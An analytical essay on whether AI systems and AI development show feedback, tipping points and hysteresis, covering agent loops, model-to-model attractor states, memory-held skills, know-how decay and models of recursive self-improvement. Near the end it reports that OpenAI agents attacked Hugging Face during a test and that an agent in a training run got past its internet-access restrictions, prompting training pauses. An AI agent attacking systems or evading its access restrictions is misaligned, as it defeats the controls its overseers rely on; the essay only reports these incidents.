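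Scaffolds with limited memory can also produce a recovery by themselves. In the bounded loop, the inserted text dropped out of the context after 10 to 15 steps. The model may have stopped seeing the disturbance, although its later replies could still carry traces of it. With full history, the text stayed in the context, so the disturbance continued. To separate these effects, an experimenter could delete the inserted text after a few steps but keep the replies the model had written since the insertion. If the loop still stayed in its new cluster, those replies would be keeping it there.

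The update rule mattered even more when each output replaced the whole context. Almost every run switched when the inserted text became the entire next state, but only 12–32% switched when the model saw the text for one step and the scaffold did not save it. An evaluator who tested only the first case might conclude that the model itself switches easily.

The result also depends on how long the loops run before the final measurement. With full history, the share of runs still in the cluster they had jumped to seemed to fall from 51% to 32% as the insertion grew from 1,500 to 2,000 tokens. When Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps, the shares were 53% and 46%, so most of the drop had come from stopping too early.

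This single-author preprint studies one small model, with a partial replication on another small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano. The clusters describe the content of the text and don't measure whether an agent still does its job correctly. But the protocol has most of what a recovery experiment needs: undisturbed pairs, disturbances of several sizes, more than one kind of memory, and a check long after the disturbance.

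*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026), a study of single answers, shows what can go wrong without matching controls. Akarlar used questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes falsely. While the model was writing, Akarlar replaced some of its internal activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) with those from another run. At the most effective layers, activations from a false answer turned 87.5% of correct runs false, while activations from a correct answer corrected only 33.3% of false runs.

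Akarlar interprets the difference as evidence of a state that is easy to enter and hard to leave. But the model was right only 10.4% of the time when it answered these questions afresh, so false answers were probably common regardless of the intervention. The study also has no control that inserts activations from one correct run into another. With 24 trials per condition on one small model, this is weak evidence of two stable states.

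### An agent with an explicit state variable

A scaffold can also give an agent a state variable whose equations the experimenter knows. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, added an artificial mood to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. At every turn, a word-based program rated the tone of the conversation, the scaffold updated the mood, and the mood went into the next prompt. If a is the mood, s the tone and u the speed at which the mood changes, the update is

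u(t+1) = μ u(t) + (1 − μ)[s(t) − a(t)]

a(t+1) = a(t) + u(t+1)

The inertia μ determines how much of the previous speed carries over. Each 25-turn conversation followed a fixed script in which the user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan measured hysteresis as the area between the mood's path down and its path back up. The half-lives in the table are calculated from the equations for a constant tone.

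| Condition | Hysteresis area | Runs that recovered | Half-life of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored mood | 0 | 0 of 5 | – |
| μ = 0 | 4.36 | 5 of 5 | gone after one turn |
| μ = 0.8 | 6.85 | 5 of 5 | 6 turns |
| μ = 0.95 | 21.19 | 0 of 5 | 27 turns |

The agent without a stored mood has zero hysteresis by construction. Its mood stayed near zero throughout, so it never met the definition of recovery. With μ = 0, the equations only copy the tone with a delay of one turn, but this was enough to produce an area of 4.36.

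These areas measure lag. At any constant tone the equations have only one resting point, a = s, and so no second stable state. The agent with the highest inertia failed to recover because the friendly part of the conversation lasted only 12 turns, less than half of its 27-turn half-life. It should have recovered in a longer conversation.

A second stable state could appear if the mood strongly affected the agent's replies and the replies then affected the measured tone. Suppose that

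s = tanh(1.5a + h)

where h is the friendliness of the user and the function tanh keeps the tone between −1 and 1. When h is 0, the mood can rest at either +0.86 or −0.86. An agent in the bad mood then stays there until h rises above 0.21, and one in the good mood stays there until h falls below −0.21. This scaffold would have two folds and true hysteresis, with the same frozen weights throughout.

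Subaharan's agent probably did not have this much feedback. The five runs in each condition hardly differed even though the model's words were randomly sampled, so its replies seem to have had little influence on the mood. A direct test would keep the user's tone constant and start some agents in a good mood and others in a bad one.

### Where long conversations end

When two copies of a model talk freely, their conversations often end in similar ways. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports its tests of the model, describes an example. Conversations between two copies of Claude drifted towards consciousness, gratitude and spiritual themes, and sometimes ended in little more than symbols. One of 200 conversations, each 30 turns long, contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called the end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained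 the model to reach it.

Similar states occur in other developers' models. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual or symbolic phases in the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach them.

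Conversations repeatedly reach this state, which suggests that it attracts them from different starting points, and they stay there, which suggests that it is stable. But nobody in these experiments disturbed a conversation after it had arrived. By then the context is full of spiritual text, so a model that mostly continues what it reads would stay there even if nothing would bring it back after a change of subject. An experimenter could test for a restoring force by inserting a few ordinary messages about something like train timetables and seeing whether the conversation returned to its earlier theme.

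Debates on set topics also end differently for different models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial subjects for 20 turns and compared the content and style of their final replies. Debates between copies of one model started out alike and moved towards a region typical of that model. This also happened when the models weren't assigned sides, and selected debates repeated with three seeds ended in comparable regions.

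The repeated debates are better evidence of separation than one of Ko and Geiping's statistics, which divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points. They treat values above 1 as a sign of separation, but the average squared distance equals the sum of the two spreads plus the squared distance between the two centres. The score is therefore above 1 for any two groups whose end points vary, and two identical groups would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2, and the highest score was 4.08.

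When two different models debated, each tended to move towards its partner's usual end point. Claude Haiku strongly influenced the others, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The partner was present throughout, so this was a lasting change in conditions. To measure recovery, researchers could swap the partner for a few turns, then bring back the original and see whether the debate returns to its usual region.

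In Lopez-Sola and colleagues' study, how most conversations ended depended on which model was talking, as if each model had one usual end point. This is also different from one model having two stable states. A fold would require the same model, given the same prompt, to remain in ordinary conversation or in the spiritual state depending on where it started.

In Anthropic's automated audits, Claude entered the spiritual state within 50 turns about 13% of the time, even when it had a specific task. The task may keep most conversations in an ordinary state that they occasionally leave by chance. If the chance of leaving were the same on every turn, half would have left after about 250 turns. Alternatively, 13% of the tasks may have led almost inevitably to the spiritual state, while the others never would. Longer runs would distinguish these possibilities. Starting the same task from both ordinary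 and spiritual transcripts would show whether both states can last.

Johnson and Huo (2026) offer a possible mechanism in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*. They found that small models such as GPT-2 could give a good or a bad answer to the same question depending on the earlier conversation. In their simplified theory, good and bad content are two vectors, B and D, and the model continues with whichever has the larger dot product with a weighted average of the context.

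A mostly good context stays good if B·B is larger than B·D, and a mostly bad one stays bad if D·D is larger than B·D. If B and D have the same length but different directions, both conditions hold and the model has two stable states. In the example that Johnson and Huo draw, B is (0.8, 0) and D is (0.9, 0.5), so B·B = 0.64, B·D = 0.72 and D·D = 1.06. Only the bad state is stable here, and the conversation can tip only from good to bad. The theory therefore allows a second stable state but doesn't require one, and showing that earlier turns affect an answer does not tell us whether a real model has one stable state or two.

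### Skills kept in memory

An agent can also gain ability from what it stores. Reflexion, a 2023 scaffold that Kaplanski discusses, has an agent write down its thoughts on each attempt and read them before the next one. The agent's skill depends on both its fixed weights and these notes.

If an experimenter deletes the notes and every other trace of past attempts, the agent returns to its starting state, because its weights were frozen and did not change with practice. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores gives some idea of how much performance can be lost.

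Suppose instead that we remove the tutor or practice tasks that produced the notes but keep the notes. The skill may outlast its original cause. This resembles hysteresis, but a stored file, like frozen weights, has no restoring force, so any notes lost to a fault stay lost.

Feedback could make such a skill stable. Imagine that the agent writes useful notes when it succeeds, and that the scaffold discards a tenth of all notes every day to save space. Let m be the amount of useful notes, on a scale where m = 1 gives a 50% success rate, and suppose that success depends on combining several notes. A simple equation for this is

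dm/dt = r m²/(1 + m²) − 0.1m

Here r is the rate at which the agent would write notes if it always succeeded, which depends on how many relevant tasks it gets. When r is 0.25, the notes have stable states at m = 0 and m = 2, separated by an unstable one at m = 0.5.

Deleting half the notes lowers m to 1, and the agent gradually rebuilds them. Deleting 80% lowers m to 0.4, where the agent fails too often to replace the notes the scaffold discards, and the skill fades. The upper state vanishes in a fold when r drops below 0.2. Giving the agent more tasks afterwards does not restore the skill until someone supplies new notes, because without notes the agent never succeeds and so never writes any.

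The example is hypothetical, but researchers could test for this pattern in a real agent. They would delete different fractions of memory from copies of the agent, give these and some untouched copies the same further tasks, and compare the results. If the copies recovered from small deletions but not from large ones, however long they ran, that would suggest two stable states.

Memory can also carry a skill to a model trained from new random weights. An experimenter could measure how much carries over by testing the old and new models on unfamiliar tasks, each with and without the old model's notes. Suppose the notes raise the old model's score from 40% to 70% and the new model's from 60% to 75%. On the log-odds scale, the improvement is 1.25 for the old model and 0.69 for the new one, so about 55% of the benefit has carried over. The experimenter needs the new model's score without notes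 because otherwise the whole rise from 40% to 75% could look like inherited skill.

Mistakes in the notes would pass to the new model in the same way. So if a developer replaces the model but keeps the agent's memory, the carry-over coefficient can be well above zero, even if the two models share no weights or training data.

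## Testing the development process for feedback and hysteresis

An AI developer that retires a model usually keeps its staff, code, training data, chips and research tools. These form a system that lasts from one model to the next. The system's state variable is know-how, which here includes the developer's tools as well as what its staff know.

Know-how helps to create more know-how, since researchers who have solved one problem can attempt harder ones, and better models can help with the research. It also decays, because people leave or forget, and old methods may not suit new hardware. A simple equation with both effects is

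dA/dt = F + A²/(1 + A²) − δA

Here A is the stock of know-how, F is outside effort, such as investors' money, and δ is the rate at which know-how fades. The middle term is the feedback, which is small while A is small because isolated insights are of little use. It levels off at 1 because a limited number of people and chips can add only so much know-how at a time.

### Why a fold needs decay as well as feedback

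When δ is 0.4 and there is no outside effort (F = 0), know-how has stable states at 0 and 2, with an unstable one at 0.5. As F rises, the lower stable state moves up, and at F ≈ 0.042 it meets the unstable state and both vanish. Know-how then climbs to about 2.2. If the investors later withdraw completely, it settles at 2 instead of returning to 0. The upper state disappears only if F falls to −0.11, which would require outsiders to drain know-how, for instance by hiring the staff.

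| Decay δ | F at the jump up | F at the drop back | Know-how left after F has been high and returns to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no jump | no drop | keeps growing |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | −0.40 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.042 | −0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 0.7 | no jump | no drop | 0 |

Know-how survives the complete loss of outside effort only if δ is below 0.5. When δ is above about 0.65, there are no folds. At δ = 0.7, know-how rises smoothly from 0.20 to 1.00 as F goes from 0.1 to 0.2, and it retraces the same curve when F falls. The recovery rate still drops from 0.34 to 0.05 during the rise, so an analyst who saw only slower recovery could mistake this steep curve for a fold.

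Without decay, know-how never falls, and once A is above zero it grows even without outside effort. The system therefore has no stable state to lose. Someone who cut the funding would see know-how persist and might call this hysteresis, although the system can move in only one direction. A claim that AI development has a fold therefore needs evidence both of feedback and that know-how decays at a rate that is neither zero nor too high.

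Whether the loss rate is too high depends on the strength of the feedback. In ordinary units, the feedback might be vA²/(K² + A²), where v is the fastest rate at which the developer can learn and K is the stock at which learning reaches half that rate. If know-how fades at a rate k, then δ = kK/v. Measuring how fast people forget gives k, but calculating δ also requires K and v.

A short burst of funding may also end before know-how crosses the threshold at 0.5. With δ = 0.4 and F = 0.05, just above the fold, know-how takes about 30 units of time to grow from 0 to 0.5. If funding stops before then, know-how falls back to 0. At F = 0.2, reaching 0.5 takes about 3 units.

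### A fold model of the "AI singularity"

The "AI singularity" is a popular name for runaway growth in machine intelligence. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would design better ones still. *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026), a preprint from June, models this with the equation

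dX/dt = F − aX(1 − pX)(1 − qX)

where X is AI capability and F stands for outside drivers such as compute, data and investment. In one of its simulations, a = 0.4, p = 2/3 and q = 1/3. With F at zero, capability then has stable states at 0 and 3 and an unstable one at 1.5. The lower state vanishes at F ≈ 0.115 and the upper one at F ≈ −0.115, so capability would again survive the complete withdrawal of its outside drivers.

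The preprint is mainly about whether capability could become infinite. If q is zero, there is no upper state, and once the lower one has vanished, X reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, if dX/dt = X² and X starts at 1, it reaches 10 after 0.9 units of time, 100 after 0.99, and infinity after 1. With any positive q, however small, growth eventually levels off, so the infinity results from leaving the limit out of the equation.

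The equation comes from climate research, where X was a temperature. The preprint calls applying the equation to AI an analogy and states that it does not derive X from AI engineering. The equation's two folds follow from the choice of a cubic and are not findings about AI.

The most doubtful part is the term −aX, which the preprint describes as constraints or difficulties that impede progress. Difficulties usually slow progress without reversing it. If each advance takes twice as much work as the last, capability rises more and more slowly but does not fall. But −aX makes capability shrink whenever the outside drivers stop, and this shrinkage creates the low stable state. The preprint reports no measurement of such a loss.

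*Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) explicitly models both the loss of knowledge, for example through obsolescence, and the way existing knowledge helps create more. Its parameter values come from data on patent filings. But a patent stays on file even when nobody can practise the invention any more, so filings are a poor guide to how fast know-how disappears.

### Acceleration is not bistability

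Most models of AI-driven research ask whether progress will speed up. Let A now be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to reach the same capability. In the simplest case,

dA/dt = A^ε

Each time A quadruples, its percentage growth rate halves if ε is 0.5 and doubles if ε is 1.5. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the second case self-sustaining acceleration if it happens without growth in outside inputs. A has no stable state in either case.

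With decay added, the equation for efficiency becomes dA/dt = A^ε − 0.4A. If ε = 0.5, efficiency settles at 6.25 from any positive starting value. If ε = 1.5, efficiency fades to zero when it starts below 0.16 and grows without limit when it starts above that threshold. A second stable state would also require a limit on the feedback, which the know-how equation has.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, considered what happens once AI does all the research. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. Cunningham and colleagues extended this to research that AI only partly automates. Their condition for acceleration multiplies three quantities:

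(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. For the third quantity they used 6.5, the number of points Epoch's index rises when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). With these values, acceleration requires each extra point on the index to raise research effort by at least 15%.

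Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point of improvement in Claude raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, which had improved by 16 points since the company released its coding tool. At that rate, the whole loop has a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have needed about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but also that the effect of each point is growing.

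The result depends heavily on the return to research. In one estimate they list, algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the return would be about 2.1, and the requirement would drop to about 7% per point, below their estimate of 9%. The calibration therefore does not establish whether acceleration has begun. In a separate note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

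Even a confirmed acceleration would not settle whether there is hysteresis, because nothing decays in these models, so algorithmic efficiency would stay the same even if all research stopped. In one example from the paper, capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. With T fixed, capability stops rising at T² once A reaches T. Halving the compute would then cut capability to a quarter, and restoring the compute would return capability to T².

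A burst of progress can also look like a jump between two stable states when there is only one. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI improves only one of them. Even if AI makes that part free, total efficiency no more than doubles, so progress speeds up and then levels off. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI research agents to robots that help pick apples in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, and note a common view that the agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. If that continues, their help should fade as the easy improvements run out.

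### Does a setback fade or grow?

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, comes closer to the theory of early warnings, because he asks what happens to a small deviation from the path of progress. The answer depends on a reproduction number

R = g/σ

g measures how strongly a gain in capability raises later research productivity, and σ measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. A deviation fades if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. If the feedback acts without delay, the recovery rate is vσ(1 − R), where v is the speed of progress. With vσ = 1 per year, the recovery rate falls from 0.5 per year at R = 0.5 to 0.1 at R = 0.9 and zero at R = 1. A feedback delay of half a year slows recovery further.

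This is critical slowing down, but the path does not vanish at R = 1, and there is no other path to jump to. The change is smooth, so a process that has just become self-amplifying looks much like ordinary progress. R can also drop below 1 again as research gets harder. In Burtsev's simulations, the gains from a period of amplification persist after it ends because capability never decays in his model, so their persistence does not show that the system has settled in a second stable state.

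A developer can recover from a setback in capability while remaining just as far behind in time. When the level of capability alone determines how fast it grows, a developer that loses a year reaches every later level exactly one year late. Burtsev's path without feedback is x = t/(24 + t), with t in years and x running from 0 to 1. A developer one year behind on this path trails by 0.040 at the start and by 0.011 after 24 years. It has closed almost three quarters of the capability gap but is still a full year behind. Analysts should therefore measure setbacks in time as well as in capability. If the delay shrinks, something is helping the developer catch up.

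Rivals could provide that help. Burtsev shows that developers can be self-amplifying as a group even when none is self-amplifying on its own. Suppose two identical developers each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work and gain another 0.5 from each other's. A setback that hits both grows, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1. If it hits only one, the difference between them has a reproduction number of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and fades quickly. Someone who compared the struggling developer with its rival would see a rapid recovery, even though nothing was returning the industry as a whole to its earlier path.

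### What the laboratories' figures measure

Developers have published figures on how much AI contributes to their research. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff moved from pasting snippets from chatbots to using agents that edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's figure that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

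The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced. Spending climbed steeply from late July, which Willison guesses is when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

These figures show rapid adoption, but lines of code and dollars are inputs to research. Estimating the strength of the feedback would require knowing how much a better model improves the next one. A share such as 80% also cannot exceed 100%, so it must level off even if the feedback keeps getting stronger.

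The figures also do not show whether research could return to its old state. Staff used better tools more as they became available, which is a response to changed conditions. A developer could test this by giving some randomly chosen teams only the older tools for a few weeks, then restoring the new ones. If those teams' output fell to its earlier level and recovered as soon as the new tools were restored, there would be no sign of hysteresis.

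### What would remain after a cut in compute?

If investors withdraw and a developer's training compute falls to its level of three years earlier, capability may or may not fall back too, depending on what the observer measures.

Stored weights keep their abilities for as long as someone can afford to run them, and a developer cannot recall weights it has published. A chart of the best score so far cannot fall either, by definition. This kind of permanence comes from storage, not from a restoring force.

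New models would also be better than those from three years earlier, because reaching a given capability takes less compute over time. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency instead triples each year, as in their calibration, a given amount of compute achieves after three years what would have taken 27 times as much at the start, which is worth about 21 points on Epoch's index.

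A plot of capability against compute would therefore show a loop, with the path down well above the path up. The methods changed between the two passes, which could produce a loop that looks like hysteresis. To check, the developer could train a model with the reduced compute and the methods of three years earlier. If that model lies on the path up, better methods account for the whole loop.

Whether those methods would survive a long cut depends on how much of them the developer has written down. A public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible gives some idea of how much work such methods take to develop. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% gain in speed took them about 16 hours of work, though it stressed that this figure is very uncertain. At that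 rate, a 33-fold gain would take about 350 compounding 1% steps, or some 5,600 hours.

Anyone can now copy the code and get the whole gain without those hours. But most of the contributors' time went into ideas that did not work, and the finished code contains only the ones that did. A new team could run the code immediately and still repeat many of the old mistakes when trying to improve it. In the know-how equation, the experience behind the code may decay quickly even though the code itself hardly does.

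### Know-how that fades when practice stops

Nuclear weapons design is the best-known case of a technology that people might lose. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on interviews with designers, who relied on judgement they had gained through practice and could not fully write down. It argues that if design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, the weapons would to some extent be uninvented. Britain's experience supports the idea that documents and a proof of concept are not enough. British scientists had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, yet Britain took from January 1947 to October 1952 to develop and test its own.

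The bombs already in storage would remain, just as stored model weights would. Reinventing the bomb might also be easier than inventing it was, because people would know it was possible and have better computers. The case shows that know-how can decay, but it does not show that the thresholds for losing and regaining it are different.

In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) studied how many hours of labour Lockheed needed to build each TriStar airliner. The hours fell as workers gained experience and rose again after production slowed. He estimated that Lockheed lost about 39% of its accumulated experience each year, which corresponds to a decay rate k of 0.49 per year and a half-life of 1.4 years.

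If know-how in AI faded at the same rate, the know-how equation would have a fold only if v/K, which sets the strength of the feedback, were above about 0.75 per year. Know-how would survive the loss of all outside effort only if v/K were above about 0.98 per year. Nobody seems to have measured v/K for an AI developer. AI research also differs from building airliners, because researchers can keep old experiments and code, while their methods change much faster than an aircraft design.

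If know-how decays at this rate, early-warning statistics would probably be useless even if there were a fold. A deviation in know-how would take about two years to shrink by a factor of e, and longer near the fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so it grows by a factor of e in about ten months. The ratio of response time to the time over which conditions change is therefore about 2.4. Clarke and colleagues found that early-warning statistics worked only when the ratio was below about 0.1.

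AI tools could make know-how fade faster by taking over the practice that maintains it. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) cite a study in which endoscopists who had worked with AI for 12 weeks found 21% fewer precancerous growths without it. Their own model, which describes users rather than laboratories, has one stable state in which people keep their skills and another in which they delegate everything and lose them.

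Park and colleagues call the loss nearly irreversible, but their equations suggest otherwise if people can no longer delegate. Skill H, on a scale from 0 to 1, then follows

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)

where α is the speed of learning. They give the timescale of recovery as 100/α, which describes only the very slow start. Learning speeds up as skill returns, and H gets from 0 to one half in about 4.6/α. The skill-less state lasts only while people remain free to delegate.

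Two other models also have a threshold for human skill. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), skill collapses if it falls below a minimum level, even though a high-skill state still exists. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), knowledge collapses at a fold as AI makes reasoning contribute less to learning. Recovery slows before the fold roughly as theory predicts, with the recovery rate halving when the distance to the fold falls to a quarter of its earlier value. All of these folds follow from assumptions about how people learn and forget, and no one has tested them on a research team.

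If something similar happened in a laboratory, a developer that lost its AI tools might do worse than it did before it adopted them, because its staff had stopped practising. The trial with older tools would show this if teams that had relied on AI for a year did worse without it than they had before. The trial could also run long enough to see whether their skills returned.

To test know-how as a whole, a developer would ask a team to train a small model to a fixed standard from new random weights, with a fixed amount of compute and without its old code. It would repeat this with teams that had stopped such work for different lengths of time. To look for two stable states, it would then give every team the same modest support. If teams with a short break recovered and those with a long break kept getting worse, there would be a threshold between them.

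### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

Hysteresis can also arise without forgetting, because some costs are sunk, meaning a company cannot recover them by closing down. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) works out the consequences. Suppose that building a data centre and a team costs $100 million, running them costs $30 million a year, and investors require a 20% return. If revenue stays constant, a developer should start only when it exceeds 30 + 0.2 × 100 = $50 million a year. Once the developer has spent the $100 million, it should continue as long as revenue exceeds the annual running cost of $30 million.

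If revenue rises from 25 to 55 and then falls to 40, the developer starts operating and continues, although it would not have started at 40. When revenue is between 30 and 50, whether the developer operates depends on its history.

Uncertainty widens the gap, because waiting has value both for a company deciding whether to enter and for one deciding whether to leave. If revenue has no trend but fluctuates randomly by about 20% a year, Dixit's model gives an entry threshold of about 68 and an exit threshold of about 22. Revenue might then have to fall by more than two thirds before a company that had entered would leave.

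This kind of hysteresis can occur without a fold in know-how or critical slowing down. A developer with revenue of 31 may recover from a failed training run as quickly as one with revenue of 60, until it decides to close. Outsiders would learn more from its costs and revenue than from the autocorrelation of its benchmark scores.

The size of the gap depends on how long the investment lasts. Suppose the $100 million instead pays for a model that is obsolete after a year. Revenue from each new model must then cover $120 million for the investment and its return, plus $30 million in running costs. The threshold is therefore $150 million both for a newcomer and for a developer deciding whether to train its next model. The two thresholds differ only if some assets, such as data centres and experienced teams, outlast the model.

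### The training pauses of 2026

Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on tipping points in nature and society, describes two ways to measure the resilience of a social system. Researchers can track long-term changes in its autocorrelation or measure how quickly it recovers from a known disturbance. AI developers have released too few generations of models to track changes in autocorrelation, but the training pauses of 2026 look like an opportunity to measure recovery.

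OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic described pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

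These pauses were too short to test for a fold in know-how. Even if all practice had stopped, two weeks at Benkard's rate would have erased about 2% of the developers' experience. In the know-how equation with δ = 0.4, a developer with no learning or outside effort would take about 3.5 units of time to fall from the upper state at 2 to the unstable state at 0.5. At Benkard's rate, the same three-quarters loss would take 2.8 years. The developers also kept their staff, code and chips, and much of their other work continued.

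A two-week delay would be hard to see in test scores because ordinary differences between models are much larger than its effect. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues measured, the delay amounts to 0.02 units of capability, or a task time horizon about 8% shorter. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but the release is little evidence about recovery, because the company had already assessed the model's abilities in early August.

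A broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. It plans to resume training once it is confident it has additional safeguards.

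This pause has no fixed end, so it could become a larger disturbance than the earlier ones, but it will be hard to interpret. OpenAI chose to pause because of what its models had done, and the new safeguards may permanently change how it trains them. If later models improve more slowly, the cause could be lost momentum or stricter controls. Anthropic is a poor comparison because it had its own pause. If developers learn from each other's work, OpenAI could also catch up with its rivals even though the whole industry had been set back.

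OpenAI could learn more about the pause's effects from a small, standard training task than from the scores of its next flagship model. Its researchers could repeat the task when the pause ends and every month afterwards, with the same compute and safeguards, and compare the hours they need with records from before the pause. If they need no more hours, the pause did not damage their know-how. If they need more at first but the excess shrinks, its rate of decline measures how quickly the development process recovers.
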